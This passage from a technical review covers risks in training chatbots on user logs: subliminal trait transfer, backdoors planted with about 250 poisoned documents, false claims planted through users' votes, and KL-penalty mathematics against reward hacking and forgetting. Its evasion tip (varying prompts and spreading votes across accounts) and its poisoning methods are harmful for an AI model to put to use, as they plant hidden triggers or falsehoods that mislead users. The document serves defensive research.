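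Cloud and colleagues found that the trait transferred only when the teacher and the student shared a base model. Later work has found some transfer between different base models, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when the base model is shared. One explanation is that the trait changes which number the teacher writes at a few points in a list. Nief and colleagues cite experiments by Schrodi and colleagues in which leaving these points out of training removed the effect.

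Researchers disagree about how easily this happens in practice. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models, and none for a complex belief such as the superiority of AI to humans. Nief and colleagues found that the trait largely disappeared if the system prompt changed between training and testing. They saw transfer when they trained the student with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. Transfer was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size, and they concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA.

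Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (step size) for LoRA additions of every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest additions transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

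Measures meant to limit how far a student changes often strengthened the transfer. In one experiment, the student was trained with a KL penalty, weighted by β, on pairs of better and worse answers from existing data. The pairs were selected because a teacher with a hidden preference for owls would favour the better answer more strongly. At β = 0.02 the student barely acquired the preference in one of the datasets, while raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. All these experiments used simple traits, so the result may not hold for complex ones, but it is a reason not to assume that a KL penalty will stop what a filter has missed.

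Online training meets the main condition for subliminal learning, because an earlier version of the same model wrote the logged answers. Suppose a developer finds that a chatbot has become sycophantic and removes every flattering answer from the log. Training an older, non-sycophantic checkpoint on the remaining answers might still bring back some of the sycophancy, because the sycophantic model wrote them. Similarly, a model could learn to favour a business's products if the business instructs the chatbot to do so and the developer trains on the resulting conversations without that instruction. Both examples are inferences, since the experiments used deliberately biased teachers. Work on subliminal learning also concerns a single round of training, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes.

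*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes STIFLE, a method that identified a hidden trait without a description of what to look for. The tests covered only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with a small LoRA adapter. The method also assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks.

### A small number of poisoned examples

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it. Researchers used to describe the bad data needed to plant one as a percentage of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the absolute number of bad documents matters more. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to make the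 model write gibberish after a trigger.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Fine-tuning, which is closer to online training, gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included examples in which it complied after a trigger. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of these examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment, so it is not a general threshold for other behaviours or forms of training.

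If the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the data, a filter that catches 90% of them forces an attacker to submit ten times as many, but growth in honest traffic gives little protection. Missed examples might also add up over successive updates. At ten per update, 250 would get through in 25 updates, or a little over five days on a five-hour cycle. This calculation assumes that their effects accumulate fully, but Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. Their gibberish documents would also be easy to filter, unlike plausible answers written to poison the model.

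### False claims planted through votes

An attacker may not need to write the bad answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who can only send prompts and vote on the replies. Such a user can prompt a model so that it sometimes states a falsehood, and give a thumbs-up when it does. The log then contains a real user's approval of an answer that the model wrote.

A simulation of this attack used KTO to train Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it chose the false one 5% of the time before training and up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Even 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones gave a rate of 73%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so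 that test would not have revealed the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. In training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The effect was more serious for insecure code, where the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its open-ended solutions with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than replacing what it knows. Another training method, DPO, also had a small effect on answers about the invented animal, which were false in 11% of the multiple-choice tests and 5% of the open-ended ones.

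The experiments used small open models and a constructed log, and commercial developers may have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues could not test. Checking single answers would miss the pattern this approach leaves, but a developer who compared conversations across users would notice hundreds of votes for the same unusual claim after similar and rather contrived prompts. An attacker could hide this pattern by varying the prompts and spreading the votes over many accounts, so the developer would also need to check the claim against an independent source.

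## How a KL penalty limits an update

A KL penalty discourages every change in the model's probabilities, so the model changes only where the training signal is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. Unlike a filter, the penalty applies whether the training examples are good or bad.

### The penalty in reinforcement learning

With a KL penalty, the developer trains the model π to maximise

E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

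where the first term is the average reward for the model's own answers, π_ref is the reference model and β is the penalty strength. For a single prompt this problem has an exact solution. Write r(y) for the reward of answer y, so that the objective becomes

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Now define the distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

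β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is optimal when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results, which is why Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls π* the "reward-tilted reference".

Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 1%, and the data stream rewards it by 1 more than the only alternative. The answer's odds start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β):

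| β | Odds multiplied by | New probability | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

Because β appears in an exponent, moderate changes in it have large effects. At β = 0.5 the answer remains rare, but at β = 0.1 it almost completely replaces the alternative.

The calculation is the same whether the answer is harmful or a needed improvement. A penalty of β = 1 keeps the model from often trying to talk a user out of booking a ticket, but it also leaves the model giving the old sales tax rate 97% of the time after the rate has changed. A developer who wants the model to give the new rate 95% of the time needs a β of about 0.13, and at that strength the model would also give the harmful answer 95% of the time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning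 from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a wrong reward can do without correcting the reward.

The answer's probability under the reference model does matter. With the same reward advantage and β = 0.1, an answer that started at one in a million reaches only about 2%, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. But praise for a business plan, which the reference model in the earlier example gave half the time, reaches 73% even at β = 1. The penalty therefore protects better against bizarre new behaviour than against an existing habit, such as flattery, becoming stronger.

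The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so β values from different studies are not directly comparable.

### The penalty in supervised training

A supervised update has no reward. The developer minimises the cross-entropy on the logged answers plus a penalty:

−Σ p_data(y) · log π(y) + β · KL(π_ref‖π),

where p_data(y) is the share of the training examples for this prompt that contain answer y. The only part of KL(π_ref‖π) that depends on π is −Σ π_ref(y) · log π(y), so the two terms combine into

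−Σ [ p_data(y) + β · π_ref(y) ] · log π(y).

This is the ordinary cross-entropy on a mixture of two sources, and its minimum is the mixture itself:

π*(y) = ( p_data(y) + β · π_ref(y) ) / (1 + β).

The penalty thus has the same effect as adding β answers from the reference model for every logged answer. At β = 0.5, a third of the combined answers come from the reference model.

If every logged example contains an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, the updated model gives it 50.5% of the time at β = 1 and 91% at β = 0.1. If only a tenth of the examples contain the answer, its probability cannot rise above 10% at any β. The optimum of the reinforcement objective depends on an answer's reward, but not on how often the answer appears in the log.

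Both formulas assume that a model can adjust its probabilities for each prompt separately and that it trains until it reaches the optimum. A real update usually stops earlier, and changing the probabilities for one prompt also changes them for others.

### The order of the two distributions

KL(π‖π_ref) averages over the updated model's answers, so it is large when that model often gives answers that the reference model rarely gave. KL(π_ref‖π) averages over the reference model's answers, so it is large when the updated model has stopped giving answers that used to be common.

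A developer can use either order in either kind of training. For reinforcement learning with the order reversed, Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the optimum

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) ),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Applied to the answer that starts at 1%, the formulas give these final probabilities (in the last column, every logged example contains the answer):

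| β | Reinforcement, KL(π‖π_ref) | Reinforcement, KL(π_ref‖π) | Supervised, KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% | 91% |

In reinforcement learning, reversing the order to KL(π_ref‖π) lets the rare answer grow further when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, it stops the old answer from disappearing. At β = 0.1, the old answer keeps about 10% of the probability, compared with 0.4% under the usual order. The usual order therefore suits a developer who worries about new behaviour, and the reversed order suits one who worries about forgetting. The reversed order was also Shenfeld and colleagues' best predictor of forgetting, although the usual order predicted it almost as well.

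### Estimating the divergence

An exact comparison of the two models at each token covers the entire vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, so many programs use only the token that the model actually wrote. Let ρ be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the updated model's. There are three common estimators, known as k1, k2 and k3 from a note by John Schulman. The table applies them to the chatbot that praises a business plan with probability 0.9, where the reference model's probability was 0.5:

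| Estimator | Formula | If it praises | If it criticises | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log ρ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | ½ · (log ρ)² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

The true divergence is 0.37, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is too low. When the models are close, k3 is more useful than k1 because it fluctuates much less. For example, if the updated model praises with probability 0.55, the true divergence is 0.005. A single sample of k1 is either 0.095 or −0.105, while a single sample of k3 is either 0.0044 or 0.0057.

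### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An update can be wrong even when the estimate of the divergence is accurate. The developer can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the loss and let the software differentiate it. These methods give different updates because the weights determine both the value of ρ for each answer and how often the model gives that answer. Differentiating the estimate accounts only for the change in ρ.

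When k1 is used in the loss, Tang and Munos show that its gradient is zero on average. In the business-plan example, as the log-odds of praise rise, log π changes at a rate of 0.1 for praise and −0.9 for criticism. Praise occurs 90% of the time and criticism 10%, so the average is 0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.9 = 0. The penalty therefore adds noise to the update without restraining it, whatever the value of β.

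Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), so a developer who intended the usual order gets the reversed one. In the example, this pulls the model back about twice as hard as the intended penalty would. Tang and Munos call this restraint incidental because it comes entirely from the term ρ − 1, which is included to reduce noise. Without that term, the estimate of the divergence is still valid, but the restraint disappears. Differentiating the k2 estimator gives the correct gradient if the data are on-policy, although the estimator's value is inaccurate.

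Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the consequences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with a program checking the answers, at values of β from 0.05 to 1:

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
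| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Reversed order, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable methods, putting k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its scores for Qwen were on average 6% higher (in relative terms) on maths tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, they were 16% and 4% higher. Part of the difference could arise because the same β restrains the model by different amounts in the two methods. For Qwen, a smaller β also gave higher accuracy with either method. This is unsurprising when a program checks the answers, because such a reward contains few errors for the penalty to guard against.

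Another flaw of differentiating the penalty token by token is that it ignores each token's influence on later ones. For example, if a chatbot begins its reply with "Great plan", this choice affects the divergence in the rest of the reply.

Online training can involve stale data, meaning answers written by an older version of the model. None of the four combinations gives the correct gradient on such data. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that k2 in the loss also becomes biased, though generally less than k1 or k3. An imperfect penalty can still help. When Shah and colleagues trained on answers from outdated versions of a model, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, both with β = 0.005, stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty. But Fallah and colleagues' REINFORCE++ runs collapsed on old examples despite a β of 0.01.

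### The cost of the reference model

The penalty requires a second forward pass, in which the reference model computes probabilities for every training answer without adjusting any weights. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the extra pass adds about a third to the step. It adds proportionally less to the whole cycle, which also includes generating answers.

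Memory can be the greater obstacle, because the developer has to hold a second copy of the weights. LoRA makes this copy unnecessary, because it trains only a small addition to the model (the adapter), and switching the adapter off restores the reference model. The developer still has to run the second pass, but needs little extra memory. This works directly only if the reference is the model from before the adapter's training.

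### Origin and present use

Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty in 2017 to fine-tune models that generate sequences, and in 2019 to train dialogue models on people's implicit preferences. Ziegler and colleagues then applied it to pretrained language models, also in 2019, in the first work to fine-tune such models with human feedback.

Ziegler and colleagues did not fix β. They chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β after each step:

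βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + 0.1 · e),

where e is the relative gap between the current divergence and the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the divergence is 50% above its target, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. It would take about 35 such steps to double β. The method gives each run the same budget of change, which makes runs easier to compare. Developers later went back to small fixed values. The open-source training program open-instruct, for example, uses β = 0.05 in the loss.

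Many reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are now trained without the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues trained reasoning without a KL term, and Yu and colleagues, who developed DAPO, argued that a model need not stay near its starting point if moving away improves its reasoning. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" and that the published recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. When Lambert and colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer's command line, they found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they settled on β = 0.

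Newer methods instead limit the distance between the model in training and the sampling model, the version that generated the answers. Lambert attributes the change to the length of agents' tasks. Over 20 or more turns, answers come from slightly different versions of the model, and the software for generation and the software for training produce small numerical differences. Under these conditions, the distance from the sampling model causes failures sooner than the distance from the original model does. In TMax, instability was absent in tasks with fewer than five turns and grew in tasks with more than ten.

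The established method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. For a rare token, this ratio can be large even when the change hardly affects what the model writes, as when a probability triples from 0.0001 to 0.0003. Divergence PPO (DPPO) uses the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.0002, and leaves a token out of the update if the difference is too large. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is a much larger difference, 0.3, although its ratio, 0.67, is closer to 1.

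Limits of this kind apply to each update separately, so small changes can add up. Suppose an update can raise an answer's odds by at most 5%. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at one update every five hours, the odds can be 131 times as high, which raises an answer's probability from 1% to 57%. A penalty on divergence from a fixed reference model would resist this accumulation.

Developers also drop the penalty for reasoning models because of the type of reward used to train them. Lambert notes that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimisation than rewards from a model of human preferences. Users' ratings resemble the second kind, so the success of β = 0 in mathematics is weak evidence that a chatbot can safely learn from ratings without a penalty. Developers who set β to zero can still measure the KL divergence, since a very large value usually indicates a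 bug or a broken model.

### What training changes without a penalty

A model can stay close to its starting point without a KL penalty. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version used DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and another used SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models at each token of the trained models' answers to competition maths problems. This is the average KL divergence of the two models' predicted distributions from their midpoint, so it does not depend on the models' order and cannot exceed 0.69.

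The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of the tokens for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Where DAPO changed the probabilities substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three over 80% of the time. Supervised training changed many more positions. The recipes also differed in how tightly they limited each update, so the gap between DAPO and SimpleRL does not measure the effect of a penalty alone.

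The few changes mattered a great deal. The team let the original model write the answers but replaced its choice with the trained model's wherever the two diverged strongly, up to a set number of replacements. They also tried the reverse. On the problems from the 2024 competition, the results were:

| Model writing the answer | Source of the replacements | Share of tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
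|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | DAPO | 7.8% | 8% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 10.1% | 45% | Under 9% |
| Original | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 5% | 26% | Under 9% |

Fewer than a tenth of the tokens were thus enough to account for DAPO's entire improvement. The experiment covered useful changes in mathematics, but harmful changes could be concentrated in the same way. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the average divergence per token is low, so a developer needs to check the largest divergences as well as the mean.

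### KL-regularised fine-tuning

A penalty has more change to restrain in supervised training, which alters a model more broadly. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the penalty's effect on behaviour that the new training did not target. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics or programming, and tested 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy and following instructions.

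Supervised training without a penalty shifted the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, up or down. Reinforcement learning with a very small penalty (β = 0.005) shifted them by 1.53 points. Stopping supervised training early would not have avoided the problem. In one model trained on mathematics, the instruction-following score had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint and was down by 11.8 at the end.

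Elcock and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the supervised training of two models with 3 billion weights. They made 112 comparisons with the original models and counted a score as unchanged only if a statistical test placed the difference within 5 points:

| β | Average shift (points) | Changed | Unchanged | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
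| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

A weak KL penalty barely reduced the average shift, but β = 0.5 halved it. The models' internal activity also changed less under a stronger penalty. In one model trained on mathematics, the difference between its activity on harmful and harmless requests shrank to 87% of its original size at β = 0.05, but only to 92% at higher values of β.

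A smaller shift is not always an improvement. Without the penalty, about as many scores improved as worsened, and Elcock and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the improvements too. They do not report how well the models learned mathematics or programming at each β, so it is unclear whether, or how much, the penalty hindered that learning. They trained each combination of model, method and task only once, so small differences, such as the one between β = 0 and β = 0.05, are unreliable.

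Their penalty was KL(π‖π_ref), so its optimum is not the mixture derived above. With β = 0.5, the answer that starts at 1% and appears in every training example would reach a probability of about 45% under this penalty, instead of 67%. The figures for average shift therefore do not apply to a supervised penalty that uses KL(π_ref‖π).

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The main theoretical objection to the penalty is that a small KL divergence does not guarantee good behaviour when the reward is sometimes wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of an answer and X is the error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily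 small KL divergence from the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart if the model is also no more useful than the reference. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof makes extreme answers slightly more common. Suppose the reference model's answers earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. The updated model gives such answers with probability 1/t, and otherwise behaves as before. They contribute at least t · (1/t) = 1 to the average reward, however large t is. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, and compares it with a light tail, where the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ:

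| t | How often the updated model gives such answers | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, but not the light one, the same gain in reward requires less KL divergence as the answers become more extreme. For the same reason, the formula for π* fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. The sum Z of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is then infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

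Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, the optimum's usefulness grows without bound as β approaches zero.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, using random text and answers from a chatbot. Most of the scores were consistent with light tails, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so a model could not use it to gain much reward with little divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, so a more exploitable one may exist.

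The theorem also shows only that a bad solution exists. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still produce a useful model. They are more pessimistic about a fixed limit or target for the divergence, like that of Ziegler and colleagues, because once the divergence reaches it, training can raise the reward further only by making the errors more extreme or the model less useful.

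A bounded reward prevents this failure. Thumbs-up ratings and program tests are bounded, so the theorem matters more for unbounded scores from a reward model, or for a shopping assistant whose reward is the value of each order. Clipping such a reward bounds it but can create a new error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would no longer have any reason to avoid a huge loss.

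For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average reward to √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 can change it by at most 0.1. But a small average divergence can still allow serious harm to a small group of users. Suppose a model raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 99.6% for the 2% of users who are vulnerable, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, and treats everyone else as before. Its average divergence is 0.02 · 4.56, or about 0.09, which is a quarter of the 0.37 for the chatbot that praises business plans.

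The relationship between error and usefulness matters, as does the size of the error's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the outcome also depends on how the error is coupled to the goal. In one of its examples, large errors occur mainly where the goal is poorly met, so maximising the measure minimises the goal. Kwa and colleagues describe a milder case with light tails, in which the reward is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, so the highest rewards go to mediocre answers. They think this kind of dependence explains why researchers see over-optimisation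 even with light-tailed reward models.

Another reply is to replace the KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ P(y)^α · Q(y)^(1−α), with α > 1.

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and larger values of α give more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the heavy-tailed example, the divergence with α = 2 rises from 4.6 at t = 100 to 9.2 at t = 10,000, while the KL divergence falls. A penalty on this divergence therefore grows as the exploit becomes more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the divergence keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, it also kept the trained reward closer to an independent measure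 of quality than a KL penalty did. The experiments do not measure how often the problem arises in ordinary training, because they used artificial heavy tails or direct attacks on the reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that the reward used in training correlates with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. Their penalty uses the χ² divergence, which is Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1. The average of any quantity can change by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference model. Subtracting a suitable penalty from the training reward therefore gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

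A stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as the standard deviation of the training reward times √(1 − correlation²), so a correlation of 0.6 requires 0.8 standard deviations and a perfect correlation requires no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues compare both how often the two models reach each situation and what they do there, which matters for agents whose early actions determine what they face later. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and a language model, this approach prevented much of the loss in true reward, and χ² was less sensitive than KL to the choice of penalty strength.

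The guarantee depends on a correlation that the developer can only estimate, because the true reward is unknown. To estimate it, the developer could have independent experts rate a sample of the reference model's answers, then compare those ratings with users' ratings. After concept shift, the estimate may be out of date, so the developer has to collect new expert ratings before setting the penalty.

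## Which reference model and which prompts the penalty should use

A KL penalty compares two models on a set of prompts, so the developer has to choose a reference model and the prompts. Usually, the prompts come from the new training data and the reference is the model from which training started. Both choices can leave important behaviour unprotected.

### New prompts and old prompts

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update can change its answers to old prompts much more than its answers to new ones. Suppose a week's data consists of tax questions. Training on it raises the log-odds of one tax answer by 0.2 and, as a side effect, those of praising a business plan by 2. If both probabilities started at 50%, the probability of the tax answer rises to 55% and that of praise to 88%. KL(π_ref‖π) is then 0.005 on the tax question and 0.43 on the business plan, but a penalty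 computed on the tax questions includes only the 0.005.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, tested how much this matters in practice. They built a benchmark called MRCL from five datasets that combine images with text, with tasks in answering questions about medical images, finding the shortest route, solving geometry problems, assembling jigsaw puzzles and reading financial charts. An earlier study of forgetting had used datasets two to seven years older than its model, so the model might have seen them before. Luo and colleagues chose datasets released between May and October 2025, on which the models had plenty of room to improve.

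They trained Qwen3-VL models on the five tasks one after another, without returning to earlier data. The main method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. They ran it both without a KL penalty and with a penalty computed on the current task's prompts, with β = 0.04. In the table, "learned" is the average accuracy on each task just after training on it, and "final" is the average accuracy on all five tasks at the end. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the remedy that Luo and colleagues propose.

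| Method | 2B model: learned | 2B model: final | 4B model: learned | 4B model: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 57.5% | 35.3% | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 55.9% | 44.3% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 48.8% | 42.3% | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, no penalty | 64.7% | 49.9% | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 65.3% | 53.8% | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those given supervised training, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, but they still forgot a lot. With the penalty, the models learned less, and final accuracy was higher for the larger model but lower for the smaller one. The drawback was clearest on the route-finding task. Just after training on it, the smaller model solved 54.8% of the problems without the penalty and only 25.9% with it. By the end, these had fallen to 17.1% and 4.4%.

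Luo and colleagues conclude that the usual penalty fails to mitigate forgetting, but with it the gap between learned and final accuracy shrank from 11.6 to 6.5 points in the smaller model and from 10.9 to 6.5 in the larger one. The gap may have shrunk partly because the models learned less and so had less to forget. Luo and colleagues tested only one value of β, and their tables give no margins of error.

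The result need not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that divergence on the new task's prompts predicts forgetting. They compared many ways of learning a single new task, and a method that changes the model less on the new prompts will often change it less elsewhere too. Luo and colleagues argue that this holds only when the new and old prompts are similar enough. Route-finding and financial charts have little in common, and a data stream can shift just as far when a product attracts a new group of users.

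### What a small divergence on old prompts guarantees

Luo and colleagues also prove that a small divergence on the old prompts limits the loss on the old task. Write B for the range of the reward, H for the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D for the mean of KL(π_old‖π) per token, averaged over old prompts and the old model's answers to them. The average reward on the old task then changes by at most

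B · √( H · D / 2 ).

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change to B · √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the distributions of whole answers. By the chain rule, that divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token, which equals H · D.

The factor H makes the guarantee weak for long answers. With B = 1 and H = 500, a divergence of D = 0.0001 allows a loss of 0.16, and D = 0.001 allows a loss of 0.5. At D = 0.004 the bound reaches 1, so it no longer rules out a complete loss. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05, the developer must keep D below 0.00001. Answers in the MRCL experiments could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and at that length the bound reaches 1 when D is about 0.001.

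Actual losses are usually much smaller than the bound, because it covers the case in which all the lost probability moves from the best answers to the worst. Many changes in probability affect only the wording. The bound is more useful as a guide to what the developer should measure, which is divergence on old prompts. The proof does not establish a similar bound from divergence on new prompts.

### Protecting weights when the old prompts are gone

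A developer may have had to delete the old prompts, for privacy or to save storage. CPO, the remedy in the table, tries to limit the divergence on old prompts without using those prompts.

It relies on the shape of the KL divergence near the old model. The divergence is zero when the weights have not moved, and so is its slope. For small changes it is therefore roughly quadratic:

D ≈ ½ · Σ F_k · (θ_k − θ_k,old)²,

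where θ_k is a single weight and F_k is its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the old model's token probabilities respond to that weight. (This version ignores interactions between weights.) Computing F_k would require the old prompts. CPO instead uses the distance each weight moved during training on the old task, since weights with a large F_k tend to receive larger updates.

After each task, CPO adds the weights that changed most (the top 2.5% in each block of weights for the 4B model) to a protected set. During later tasks, it applies a penalty proportional to the average absolute change in the protected weights. The 4B model's final accuracy was 67.3% with CPO and 55.9% with GSPO, and it learned each new task almost as well with CPO as with GSPO. CPO also kept the measured divergence on old prompts well below GSPO's. On 11 outside benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 59.5%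 before this training, 64.3% after CPO and 50.9% after GSPO.

The theory explains only part of this gain. When Luo and colleagues protected a random set of weights of the same size, final accuracy was 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. But when they protected the right weights with a squared penalty, the form the approximation suggests, accuracy reached only 57.4%. They attribute this to the squared penalty allowing many small changes, which add up, while an absolute penalty keeps most of the protected weights almost still.

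CPO also requires boundaries between tasks, which a data stream rarely has. If a developer treated each five-hour cycle as a task and the sets of protected weights did not overlap, every weight would be protected after 40 cycles, or a little over eight days.

### Fixed, moving and averaged references

The reference model can be the original model, the previous checkpoint, or a running average of recent ones. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared these choices in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. In their main test, Qwen2-VL-2B learned to name 200 kinds of object in ten stages of 20, with five labelled pictures of each kind.

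They noticed that equally correct answers could differ greatly in their divergence from the previous stage's model. When they rewarded only the correct answers with low divergence, the model forgot less, and when they rewarded only those with high divergence, it forgot more. Their method, RaPO, therefore adds a retention reward to the task reward:

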